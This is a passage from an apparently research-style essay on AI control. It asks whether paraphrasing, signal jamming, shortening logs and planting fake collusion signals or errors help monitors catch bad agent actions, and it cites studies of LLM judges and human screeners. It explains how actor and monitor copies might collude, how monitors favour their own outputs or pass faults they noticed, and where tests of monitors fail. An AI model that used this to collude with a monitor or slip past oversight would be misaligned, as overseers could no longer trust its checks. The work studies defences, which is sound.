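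An experiment in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) suggests how to test premise 2. Models looked for vulnerabilities in 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. They also received notes from an analysis tool, some true and others making false claims about the same operations. Compared with true notes, false assurances that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it, because the models looked for the check and found it. A general shift towards leniency or strictness would not explain this difference.

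A researcher could apply this design to monitors by replacing the tool's notes with actors' honest explanations, some correct and some mistaken, and then applying each measure to the same work. If the monitor's verdicts do not change, the test does not refute premise 2. If recall and false alarms rise together, the measure may have done no more than a lower threshold would. A rise in recall at the same false alarm rate would be a real gain.

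### Monitors that overlook what they read

Seeing a mistaken explanation would never make an ideal reader perform worse, because the reader would give it only the weight it deserved. An ideal reader would also find the one important line among 5,000. Real monitors may fail at both tasks, so premise 4 can be true of the evidence and still be misleading about what monitors detect.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, make the distinction precise for AI planners by dividing the error rate into two parts:

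error rate = lowest rate the information allows + excess from using it badly

The data-processing inequality limits only the lowest error rate possible from a given input, not a monitor's excess error above it. Suppose half of all jobs fail, and a monitor reading the full log overlooks the important line in 40% of the failed jobs. Its error rate is 20%, all of it excess, because the full log allows an error rate of 0%. Now suppose the monitor reads a ten-line summary that omits the important line in a random 10% of cases, and never overlooks the line when it is there. The lowest possible error rate rises to 5%, but the excess disappears, so the monitor's actual error rate falls from 20% to 5% and its recall rises from 60% to 90%.

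Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a general definition of what a limited reader can use. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply. In the notation used above, the usable information in Y about X is

I_𝒱(Y→X) = H_𝒱(X) − H_𝒱(X|Y)

where H_𝒱(X) is the lowest average penalty for predicting X without seeing Y, and H_𝒱(X|Y) is the lowest after seeing it, using only rules in 𝒱. The penalty is larger the less probability a prediction gave to the truth. An encrypted message has almost no usable information for someone who cannot break the code, and decrypting it creates a great deal. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it more carefully: processing can make existing information more usable without creating anything new, so the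 original inequality still holds.

Cutting the text therefore helps when it prevents more errors than the lost evidence causes. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, tested a similar trade-off with agents reconciling a ledger. They measured how errors grew with the amount of text in the conversation, and how much accuracy was lost when one agent passed notes to a fresh agent. From these figures they predicted that switching to a fresh agent every five steps would improve accuracy in tasks longer than about ten steps. It did at 20, 50 and 100 steps, the only lengths they tested. The experiment used one model on one task, and the agents were doing the work rather than checking it.

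The evidence that irrelevant text distracts models is mixed:

- Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, found that putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" weakened a model's support for "Berlin". Across four other tasks, blocking about ten of each model's attention heads, which carry information between parts of a text, from reading the irrelevant passage recovered 57% of the lost accuracy. The heads were identified in small open models, far weaker than those that developers now use as monitors.
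- Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, found that eight models reviewed code worse when their prompts included more about the surrounding program. Kumar blames diluted attention, but the longest prompts had only about 2,500 tokens (word fragments), compared with 2,000 for the shortest. The kind of material may have mattered more than its length.
- *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that completely irrelevant information barely affected most of the models it tested as safety judges.

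*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao et al., 2026), a study of code review, offers some support for both sides. Reviewers found 23.0% of the known problems when they saw only the code, and 25.9% when they could also consult the full record of how an agent had written it. With only the messages from that record, they found 29.0%. An ideal reader would do at least as well with the full record as with part of it. But reviewers with the full record opened only about a tenth of its text, so the messages may have helped because they were easier to find. The comparison also does not count false alarms.

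To test whether removing distractions helps, a researcher could give one monitor the same cases in full and in shortened form, and compare recall at the same false alarm rate. Whoever shortens the text must not know where the faults are, because using that knowledge to choose lines would add evidence. A third version, with the same amount of text removed at random, would help separate the effect of fewer distractions from that of less text. The researcher should also check how often the evidence of a fault survives the cuts, and repeat the test with stronger monitors. Shortening could help a weak monitor but hurt a strong one, because a stronger monitor makes fewer errors due to distractions but still cannot recover a line that was cut.

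## Paraphrasing and signal jamming

In paraphrasing, another model rewrites the actor's output before the monitor reads it. Suppose the agent in the branches example explains its command by writing, "These 14 branches match the pattern and look stale, so I'll delete them from the server." The other model turns this into "I plan to remove 14 branches from the server because they fit the pattern and seem out of date", and the monitor reads only the second version. The system can rewrite the command too, but then it should run the rewritten command, so that the monitor approves exactly what will run.

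### What a rewrite has to preserve

The rewriter should be a different model from the actor and should be given as little information about the case as possible. If it had the engineer's request, it might add an excuse for the deletion or omit an incriminating detail. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested how rewording affects AI judges and gave their rewriter, DeepSeek V4 Pro, only the passage it was rewriting.

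A rewrite has to keep every fact that bears on whether the action is acceptable, including names, numbers, conditions and negations. It also has to keep the agent's degree of certainty. Changing "these branches look stale" to "these branches are stale" would hide the fact that the agent could have failed to check. The rewrite removes the original wording, sentence structure, tone and any slips.

Paraphrasing can remove slips that the monitor could have used as evidence that something went wrong. For example, if the agent mentions 14 branches but lists 15, a rewriter trained to produce clear prose may make the numbers agree.

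No program can reliably check that two passages of prose mean the same thing. Xu and Gao reviewed 60 pairs of originals and rewrites by hand and judged 56 equivalent, four slightly different and none materially different. With a sample that small, up to about 5% of all the rewrites could still contain a material change. GPT-4.1 compared all 570 pairs and accepted all but one. In the exception, the original described an agent "repeating" a move three times, which was the agent's mistake in that run, and the rewrite replaced "repeating" with "say".

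Even if only 1% of rewrites changed the meaning, the monitor would receive altered explanations for 100 of the 10,000 actions in the earlier example, as many as there were bad actions. Most of these explanations would be for acceptable actions, where the changes could cause false alarms.

### Rewording the faulty step of a run

Xu and Gao asked a judge to find the faulty step in records of an agent doing household chores in a text-based game. Each record has 30 steps and came with an error already planted at one of them. In one record, the agent opened several drawers without finding the book it was looking for, then decided that the book was "accounted for" and set off to put it on the sofa. Catching an error like this should require comparing the agent's claim with what happened earlier.

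The researchers reworded the agent's reasoning at the faulty step in 285 runs. As a control, they reworded the step before it instead. In a separate test on all 311 runs, they deleted the agent's reasoning altogether:

| What the judge reads | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 285 runs | 61.1% | 58.6% |
| Faulty step reworded | 62.5% | 58.9% |
| Preceding step reworded | 59.3% | 58.2% |
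| Original, all 311 runs | 58.8% | 57.2% |
| All reasoning deleted | 15.1% | 15.1% |

Rewording the faulty step changed accuracy by +1.4 points for GPT-4.1 and +0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 5. Both changes are within the range of chance, as a 2-point loss would also be. Deleting the reasoning lowered accuracy by 43.7 points for GPT-4.1, 42.1 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 45.7 for a third judge, OpenAI's o3. The two tests are not quite comparable, because the deletion removed the reasoning from every step and the rewording changed only one. Still, the judges clearly needed the reasoning, and a faithful rewrite was about as useful to them as the original.

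The planted errors had distinctive wording, and the rewrites made it less distinctive. A simple classifier that looked at the words of each step separately picked out the faulty step in all 285 runs before the rewording and in 273 after it, though by a smaller margin. The judges did no worse after the rewording, so they were probably relying on what the agent claimed and not on how it worded the claim. Xu and Gao point out that their test cannot confirm this, because every rewrite kept the claims.

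Distinctive wording makes it harder to learn about ordinary errors from planted ones. Xu and Gao examined another collection, with 108 planted failures and 55 natural ones, which agents had made unprompted. A classifier that used only the words of the current turn located 65.7% of the planted errors but 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Task type may explain part of the classifier's gap, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other tasks. But in a larger set of 468 failures on one type of task, wording again helped only with planted errors, compared with a classifier that used each turn's position, length and form.

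A paraphrase test on planted errors could therefore exaggerate the harm from paraphrasing, by removing a giveaway phrase that honest mistakes never contain. It could also miss some harm, because a planted error may state its false claim plainly enough to survive any rewrite, while an honest mistake might show only in a hesitation or a small inconsistency. All 285 runs contained planted errors from one game, and the effect of paraphrasing on natural errors has yet to be measured.

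### Why code is harder to reword than prose

Changes of form did much more damage when models looked for faults in code. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, took 100 small test programs covering five kinds of vulnerability and removed comments and names that gave away the answer. They then altered the programs without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming variables and inserting code that has no effect, and kept the lines responsible for the vulnerability the same. Every altered program had to compile, and two researchers checked that it still did the same thing. Five failed this check and needed revision.

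Ten models judged each program and explained what was wrong with it. The researchers scored them by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of flags that are right. A flag on vulnerable code counted as right only if the model also named the true cause. The average scores were:

| What the model was told | Original code | Altered code | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
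| Nothing about the fault | 53.5 | 26.8 | 26.7 points |
| Which type of vulnerability to look for | 62.0 | 47.5 | 14.5 points |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved, and only when told what to look for. Its score rose from 51.5 to 57.8. Recall went up from 52% to 79% but precision fell from 51% to 46%, so at least some of the improvement came from flagging more code. Lu and colleagues noticed that the model recognised the alterations as artificial, which may have made it more suspicious. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may cope better.

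The kind of alteration probably matters too. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) asked nine models to predict the output of short Python programs. On one set of programs, renaming variables raised the success rate of eight models but lowered Gemini 3's from 100% to 68%. Moving the last one or two iterations of a loop outside it lowered every model's rate, including GPT-5.2's, which fell from 97% to 29%.

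That last figure may exaggerate the damage. A program without a suitable loop cannot undergo this change, and if such programs count as failures, no model could score well. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 scored 29.6% and 29.0%, and scores this close would make sense if only about 30% of the programs had a suitable loop. The gains from renaming are also doubtful, because the researchers created up to two renamed versions of each program, which may have given the models a second chance. The task also tested only output prediction, which is one part of a code reviewer's work.

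Code suffers more than prose, probably because a reader has to work out a program's meaning by following each line, whereas a sentence usually states its claim outright and a good paraphrase restates it. Extra lines and unfamiliar structure therefore make a fault harder to trace, even when the program behaves the same. Paraphrasing can also remove names that show what the code is for. In the branches example, a script might store its targets in a variable called `shared_branches`. Renaming it to `list_b` doesn't change how the script runs, but it removes a useful hint for a monitor comparing the script with the engineer's request.

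Running the code therefore cannot show whether a rewrite is equivalent for a monitor, because a rewrite can pass every software test and still remove evidence of what the agent meant to do. Some of the contrast between prose and code may also come from how much each study changed, since Xu and Gao reworded one step in thirty, while Lu and colleagues altered whole programs.

An overseer could limit the damage from paraphrasing by rewording the agent's explanation but not its code. This would protect less against collusion, since the monitor would still read the agent's original code.

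### Whether rewording weakens self-preference

Paraphrasing could improve a monitor's verdicts even when no models are colluding, if the monitor judges work by a copy of itself too leniently because the style is familiar. This self-preference would have to be large enough to affect the verdicts and come at least partly from the wording.

Recent models do favour their own answers when they rank them against others. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

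rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

A judge's bias is the number of places higher it ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If the others place an answer fifth and its author places it third, the bias is 2. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average out of a possible seven, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 200 of the questions, telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the average slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. The judges must therefore have been responding mainly to something in the answers, which could be style or content.

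A monitor usually scores one action against a threshold rather than ranking it against others, and the judges' bias towards their own answers is less clear in the scores than in the rankings. On a scale from 0 to 5, the bias averaged about 0.17 points and ranged from −0.75 to +0.67. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower. The researchers reported these results before doctors had finished reviewing the answers, so it is still possible that some judges were right to rank their own work highly.

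*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* avoids that uncertainty by using criteria that a program can check. Judges decided whether code would pass particular tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models, but these errors were rare, since 97% of its verdicts were right. On simple writing instructions, such as using no commas, only two of the twelve judges clearly favoured their own work.

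A high ratio does not have to mean favouritism. A model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code may misunderstand it again when it checks the code. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's own wrong or inferior answer with one from another model:

excess = P(judge prefers its own inferior answer) − P(judge prefers another model's inferior answer)

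Both probabilities come from comparisons with the same better answer. If a judge errs only because the question is hard, it should make the same mistake whoever wrote the inferior answer, so the excess should be about zero. On AlpacaEval instructions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own inferior answers 39.1% of the time, but the excess was only 6.8 percentage points.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. But Llama 3.3 70B still had an excess of 23.3 points on general-knowledge questions, and larger models tended to show more of the bias. The study tested mostly open models that are much weaker than current monitors, so the bias in practice could be larger than the overall figure.

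*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found less self-preference than earlier work. In one experiment, models judged selections that they or others had made, which removed differences in writing style. Self-preference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. Labelling a selection as the judge's own or another's still biased the verdicts. Ansari and colleagues got a different result when they named the authors, perhaps because their judges could already respond to the style of the answers.

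*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested rewording. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave reasons. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's, in cases where only one of the two was correct. A separate model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Human reviewers saw no difference in quality.

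Replacing words with synonyms helped judges reject their own wrong answers. For four of the judges, accuracy in these cases rose by 3 to 7 points. The judges also reacted more to changes in their own answers than to changes in other models' answers, so the synonyms probably made their own answers harder to recognize.

The benefit was smaller across all cases, including those where the judge's own answer was correct. Overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for the other three. Mistral Small 24B gained almost 7 points on its own wrong answers but lost 0.3% overall, so the synonyms must also have made it reject more of its own correct answers, much as a stricter threshold would.

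A fuller rewrite had the opposite effect. When Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival answer, so that the two answers were in the judge's own style, self-recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. They concluded that judges also favour answers they agree with, and that this becomes more visible once differences in style are gone. A paraphrase can't remove that preference without changing what the answer says. The result is also a reason not to use a copy of the monitor as the rewriter, since its paraphrases would make all work look more familiar to the monitor.

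Restyling also helped with code. Two Llama models acting as judges became better at rejecting their own faulty programs in eight of twelve comparisons after another model rewrote the programs in a different style, and they did no worse in the other four. The judges only had to choose between two programs, not name the fault, which may explain the apparent conflict with the findings of Lu and colleagues. The test covered only cases where the judge's own program was wrong, so restyling could have produced the same result by making judges less likely to choose their own code, whether or not it was correct.

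Roytburg and colleagues applied their correction to three of the models from Mahbub and Feng's main experiment. Two had no excess preference for their own wrong answers, and the third, Llama 4 Scout, had an excess of 6.5 points. Mahbub and Feng had likewise found the harmful bias mainly in their larger models. Rewording can help an honest monitor only as much as there is bias to remove, so the gain is probably small for weaker models and could be larger for stronger ones.

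Rewriting could also introduce a bias. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long tended to rank 1.3 places higher, even after accounting for who wrote it. A rewriter that pads its text might therefore make poor work look better. Xu and Gao's rewrites mostly avoided this, lengthening the faulty step from an average of 39.5 words to 40.9.

### Two meanings of signal jamming

In economics, signal jamming means interfering with what a rival can learn. Fudenberg and Tirole's *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (1986) describes a new firm that uses its current profit to judge whether a market is worth staying in. An established firm can distort this evidence, for example by cutting its prices. The new firm then earns little and cannot easily tell whether its prospects are poor or its rival is temporarily driving profits down. Everyone in the model already knows what kind of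 firm the established one is, so it is not trying to look tough.

With AI monitors, the overseer jams signals to disrupt any private understanding between the actor and the monitor. In economics, signal jamming is closer to an actor obscuring its own records so that the monitor misjudges its work. An overseer who adds noise carelessly can also make the monitor misjudge the work.

### How randomness upsets a side deal

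Randomness can also work on the deal itself, as the secret random wages do in the bribery model of Ortner and Chassang.

Suppose a worker would gain 60 if a supervisor hid a fault, and the supervisor would accept any payment that covers an expected loss of 35. A worker who knows this offers 35, and the deal always goes through. Now let the employer secretly set the loss at either 20 or 50, with equal chances, so that the average is still 35. The worker has two sensible offers:

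- An offer of 20 succeeds half the time and brings an average gain of ½ × (60 − 20) = 20.
- An offer of 50 always succeeds but brings a gain of only 60 − 50 = 10.

The worker offers 20, and half of the deals fail even though both sides could have gained from every one of them.

Ortner and Chassang found that random incentives are not always best, because the result depends on what the two sides already hide from each other. Suppose half the supervisors have a loss of 20 and half a loss of 50, and the worker cannot tell which. If the employer randomly adds or subtracts 15, the possible losses become 5, 35, 35 and 65. The worker's best offer is then 35, which supervisors would accept in three of the four cases. The added randomness raises the share of deals that succeed from half to three quarters, although the worker's average gain falls slightly, from 20 to 18.75.

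The theory transfers only partly to AI because it concerns deals in which each side wants something in return for cooperating, and two copies of a model that already share an aim would have nothing to negotiate. Where it applies, the employer randomises the supervisor's incentives but doesn't change the evidence, so an honest supervisor has as much information for catching ordinary errors as before.

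Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, instead add noise to how authorities respond to reports. In their model, a wrongdoer threatens to punish anyone who reports. If the authorities act if and only if they receive a report, their action reveals that someone reported. The authorities therefore have to weaken the link between reports and action, for instance by sometimes acting without a report. This can encourage honest reports, but it means that some reports go unanswered or some interventions are unnecessary. The noise doesn't change what the supervisor observes.

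### What noise costs a signal and what it costs the evidence

Signal jamming, as defined for AI monitors, acts on the material that passes from actor to monitor, which also contains the monitor's evidence. Two textbook calculations show why it matters whether the noise reaches the collusion signal or the evidence.

The first concerns an agreed signal with two possible values, which can carry at most one bit each time. If noise flips the value with probability p, the most information it can carry per use is

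1 − H₂(p), where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If jamming flips a one-bit signal with probability p, each use of the signal carries 1 − H₂(p) bits, where H₂ is the binary entropy. This falls to zero only when p is 0.5. When p is 0.4, H₂ is 0.971 and about 0.03 bits remain, so the signal would need about 34 uses to carry what it could carry in one use without jamming.

The second calculation concerns the monitor's evidence about the work. It uses d′, which the study of misleading explanations used to separate ability from leniency. Imagine plotting how suspicious each action looks to the monitor. Acceptable actions form one bell curve and bad actions form another, further to the right. If the two curves are equally wide,

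d′ = distance between the averages / standard deviation

A larger d′ means less overlap between the curves, and moving the threshold doesn't change it.

Suppose a monitor's scores average 0 for acceptable actions and 2 for bad ones, both with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 2. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the monitor has to set its threshold at 1.645, which catches 64% of bad actions.

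Noise that doubles the variance raises the standard deviation from 1 to √2, or about 1.41, and lowers d′ from 2 to 2/√2, also about 1.41. Because the curves are wider, a 5% false alarm rate requires a higher threshold, about 2.33. Only 41% of bad actions lie above it.

| | d′ | Recall at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 2.00 | 64% | 0.92 |
| Evidence with doubled variance | 1.41 | 41% | 0.84 |

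In the example of 10,000 actions, the monitor would catch 41 of the 100 bad ones instead of 64. The overseer could lower the threshold to catch 64 again, but this would raise the false alarm rate to about 14% and the number of false alarms from 495 to roughly 1,430.

This second loss occurs only if the noise changes the evidence itself. In the backup example, a system could vary the log's layout without changing the line that gives the number of records, and a perfect reader would still identify every failed job. But if the system reported the wrong outcome on that line 40% of the time, even a perfect reader would be wrong in 40% of cases.

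It isn't always obvious which features are evidence. Shuffling the files in a proposed change usually hides nothing, but shuffling the steps in an agent's record might hide that the agent deleted branches before checking who was using them.

Real monitors can also depend on features that carry no evidence about the fault. Xu and Gao trained four judges on the household-chores runs, in which the agent's recorded reasoning happened to stop at the faulty step. The judges found almost every error. When the researchers added one uninformative sentence to each step after the error, accuracy fell by 1 to 59 points, even though the errors were still there. In the two judges they tested further, adding the same sentence before the error did no harm. Judges without this training lost at most 2.6 points when the sentence was added after the error. Jamming could therefore hurt a monitor that has learned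 shortcuts from its training data, even if the noise leaves all the evidence intact. An overseer can check for this by comparing the monitor's recall and false alarms with and without the noise.

Some randomness may help an honest monitor. Reading order can sway a model's judgment, and researchers who study AI judges routinely vary it. Ansari and colleagues shuffled the answers separately for every judge and question. Mahbub and Feng ran each comparison twice with the order reversed, and discarded the verdict if it changed. If the files stay in a fixed order, a monitor that always overlooks faults in the last file will miss the same faults on every run. If the system shuffles the files each time, the monitor will miss different faults on different runs, and combining several verdicts can catch more of them. A single run would gain little, because shuffling only changes which faults the monitor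 overlooks.

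## Synthetic collusion signals and planted errors

Planting a synthetic collusion signal tests whether a monitor becomes more lenient, whereas paraphrasing and jamming change what the monitor reads in its everyday work.

### How the experiment works

The overseer starts with work that is certainly bad, such as 600 records of agents deleting files or branches that the user wanted to keep. Software picks 300 of them at random and adds the fake sign, which could be anything that a colluding monitor might take as evidence that the actor shares its aim. The monitor judges each record in a new conversation, and the overseer calculates

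effect of the sign = share flagged without the sign − share flagged with it

Because the records that get the sign are chosen at random, the two halves should differ only by the sign and by chance. Suppose the monitor flags 240 of the 300 records without the sign and 210 of the 300 with it. The flag rate is 10 percentage points lower with the sign, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

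A drop like that would not prove collusion, because the added text might distract the monitor or sound reassuring, as ordinary explanations did to the judges that Cai and colleagues tested. The overseer therefore needs a third group of records with meaningless text of the same length added.

The overseer can also show the monitor each record twice, in separate conversations, once with the sign and once without. An inconsistent monitor will sometimes change its verdict, but about equally often in each direction. If it switches from flagging to passing in 30 cases and from passing to flagging in 28, the sign probably made no difference. Counts of 30 and 2 would be strong evidence that it did.

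### What a null result supports

Suppose the monitor flags all 300 records without the sign and still flags all 300 after the overseer adds it. If the sign made the monitor lenient with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no lenient verdict would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The overseer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate of lenient verdicts is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

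The limit applies only to the kind of sign that the overseer planted, on that kind of work, even if 300 records carry that sign. The monitor might respond to a different sign, or it might need none because it already assumes that the actor is a copy of itself.

An honest monitor with poor recall also passes this test. If it recognises only 30% of the bad deletions, it will flag about 90 of 300 records with the sign and about 90 of 300 without it, so the difference will be close to zero. A monitor that never flags anything also passes, with a difference of exactly zero.

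Poor recall also weakens the evidence about collusion, because the sign cannot make a monitor more lenient towards work it would have passed anyway. If the monitor flags only 90 of 300 records without the sign, only those 90 can be used to test for leniency, and the limit rises from 1% to about 3.3%.

The overseer can measure recall by counting how many records without the sign the monitor flags, not just the difference in flag rates between records with and without it. But an overseer who uses blatant sabotage, to be sure that an honest monitor would recognise it, learns little about how the monitor handles subtle mistakes.

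### Planting ordinary errors

The overseer can measure how many mistakes a monitor catches by planting mistakes without a synthetic collusion signal. Software engineers have long tested their error-detection tools this way. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) applies the method to AI judges that review agents' work.

Mohammadi simulated a customer-support desk where a scripted agent handled every refund correctly. A program then made one change to a correct run, for example by issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. This produced 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault, which the judges reviewed along with 100 correct runs. To find out whether a judge was responding to the fault, Mohammadi compared its verdict on each faulty run with its verdict on the correct run that the program had altered:

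paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

A judge that flags every faulty run and none of the originals scores 1. A judge that cannot tell them apart scores 0.

| Judge and what it read | Recall | False alarm rate | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B, request and final reply | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, every step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
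| Llama 3.1 8B, every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

Llama had the best recall because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. The judge that read only the request and reply could not detect four kinds of fault, because they did not change the reply. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the kind, but it flagged the correct originals just as often. An overseer who planted errors and counted the flags, without checking the originals, would have wrongly concluded that the judge could detect these faults.

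With every step in view, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults. It did badly when the agent's reply contained an invented promise, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. Of the four such sentences the program used, the judge caught three only once in 42 cases but caught the other all 8 times it appeared. If the program had used only that one sentence, recall would have looked perfect. Testing a monitor with a planted collusion signal that has a single wording risks the same error.

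The judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, by a slightly stricter convention than the one used above. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be right.

Natural mistakes may be harder to catch than planted ones. The judge flagged 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early, but only 6 of 13 cases in which a real model stopped too early unprompted. Both judges were small models from 2024, so the rates themselves are a poor guide to how current monitors would perform.

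### Clinical errors and the evidence behind a verdict

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same paired design for agents that work with patients' records in a simulated hospital system. Starting from 193 correct runs, Ghafouri made 416 faulty ones with eight kinds of error, including actions on the wrong patient, tenfold changes in a dose and skipped laboratory tests. There were also 60 harmless edits, such as changing the order of fields, to check that the judges weren't merely reacting to altered text. Six open models judged the runs with different amounts of evidence. When the instructions told them to check each step, the average results were:

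| What the judges read | Discrimination, final answer unchanged by the error | Discrimination, final answer changed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's commands | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

With a more general instruction, judges that saw only the task and answer flagged 56% of the correct runs. Discrimination across all the errors reached 0.75 when judges saw the full record of the run. Most of the improvement came from seeing the commands and the system's responses. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered discrimination by 0.18 when the agent had misreported a value from the patient's record.

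Misreported values were the hardest errors to detect, with a discrimination of 0.45 even with the full record. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway. Indifference is the closest match for these nine, since the judge had noticed the contradiction, which rules out an honest miss, and nothing suggests collusion. Planting an ordinary error exposed this weakness, which a fake sign of coordination probably would not have done.

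Even the strongest judge would produce many false alarms if errors were rare. Ghafouri estimated that 63% of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs were faulty, but only 25% if 1% were faulty.

### Why people miss rare targets

Planted errors might also keep a reviewer attentive. The evidence comes from experiments in which people search images for a target that is usually absent. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

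People seem to miss rare targets because they become less willing to report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find.

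Many airports use a system called threat image projection to test security staff as they work. It inserts pictures of guns, bombs and other weapons into X-ray images of real baggage, then notifies the screeners afterwards that the threat was fake. Airports use the results to identify staff who need more training, and hope that screeners will get better at detecting threats by seeing them more often.

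The fakes are not always convincing. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from one European airport. The screeners judged that 24% contained artefacts, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems appeared in 34%. The researchers warn that screeners could learn to look for artefacts instead of threats, but they did not test this.

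### Whether planted targets help people find real ones

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which students searched for letters on a screen. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T, and the students received no feedback on these displays. Some students also saw 50 planted displays, called probes, mixed in with the real ones. Every probe contained a T, and the computer pointed it out after the student answered. Others saw a block of 50 extra displays, half of which contained a T.

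Both arrangements helped the students find more of the real targets, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The students also spent about 8% longer on displays without a target, which suggests that they searched more thoroughly.

The second experiment tested whether this benefit carried over to a target unlike the probe. Students looked for either a T or an O, chosen because they share no features, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the probes. Students improved more at finding a letter in the real displays when it appeared more often in the probes. When all the probes contained one letter, students did not improve at finding the other.

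The third experiment tracked eye movements and helped explain this. Students found 75.6% of the targets in the session with probes and 68.0% in the session without them, but they did not look at more items. They looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the probes. In the fourth experiment, probes improved detection of the more common letter even without feedback. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from making that letter seem more common.

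Seeing one target often might still help people find related ones. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe earlier work in which frequent pictures of one tool made people better at finding another, rarer tool, but frequent pictures of a water bottle did not help them find a gun. By analogy, an overseer who plants mistaken deletions might make a human reviewer more alert to other deletions but not to leaked passwords.

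Chen and Howe also found that planting targets can increase false alarms. They compared two ways of screening simulated mammograms. In the standard procedure, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person read each image, and the time saved was spent on images with planted tumours, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With realistic tumours, people using the alternative found more of them, but their false alarm rate almost tripled to about 20%, and they were no better at telling tumours from harmless spots. Because the alternative also changed the number of readers, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of planting.

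The two sets of results are compatible if planted targets sometimes just make people more willing to report one. A T is easy to recognise once a person looks at it, so this willingness causes few false alarms. Becker and colleagues had too few false alarms to calculate d′, which separates people's ability to detect targets from their willingness to report them. Deciding whether "clean up old branches" covers shared ones is more like judging a blurred spot on a mammogram, so planted errors would be more likely to increase false alarms in that task.

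Seeing an obvious failure may not prepare people to catch a hidden one. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent whose code sometimes had hidden defects and sometimes visibly failed its checks. People caught 38.9% of the hidden defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards. This result is consistent with the finding that a planted target has to resemble the real one, although the visible failures were not probes like Becker's.

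### Whether the benefit transfers to AI monitors

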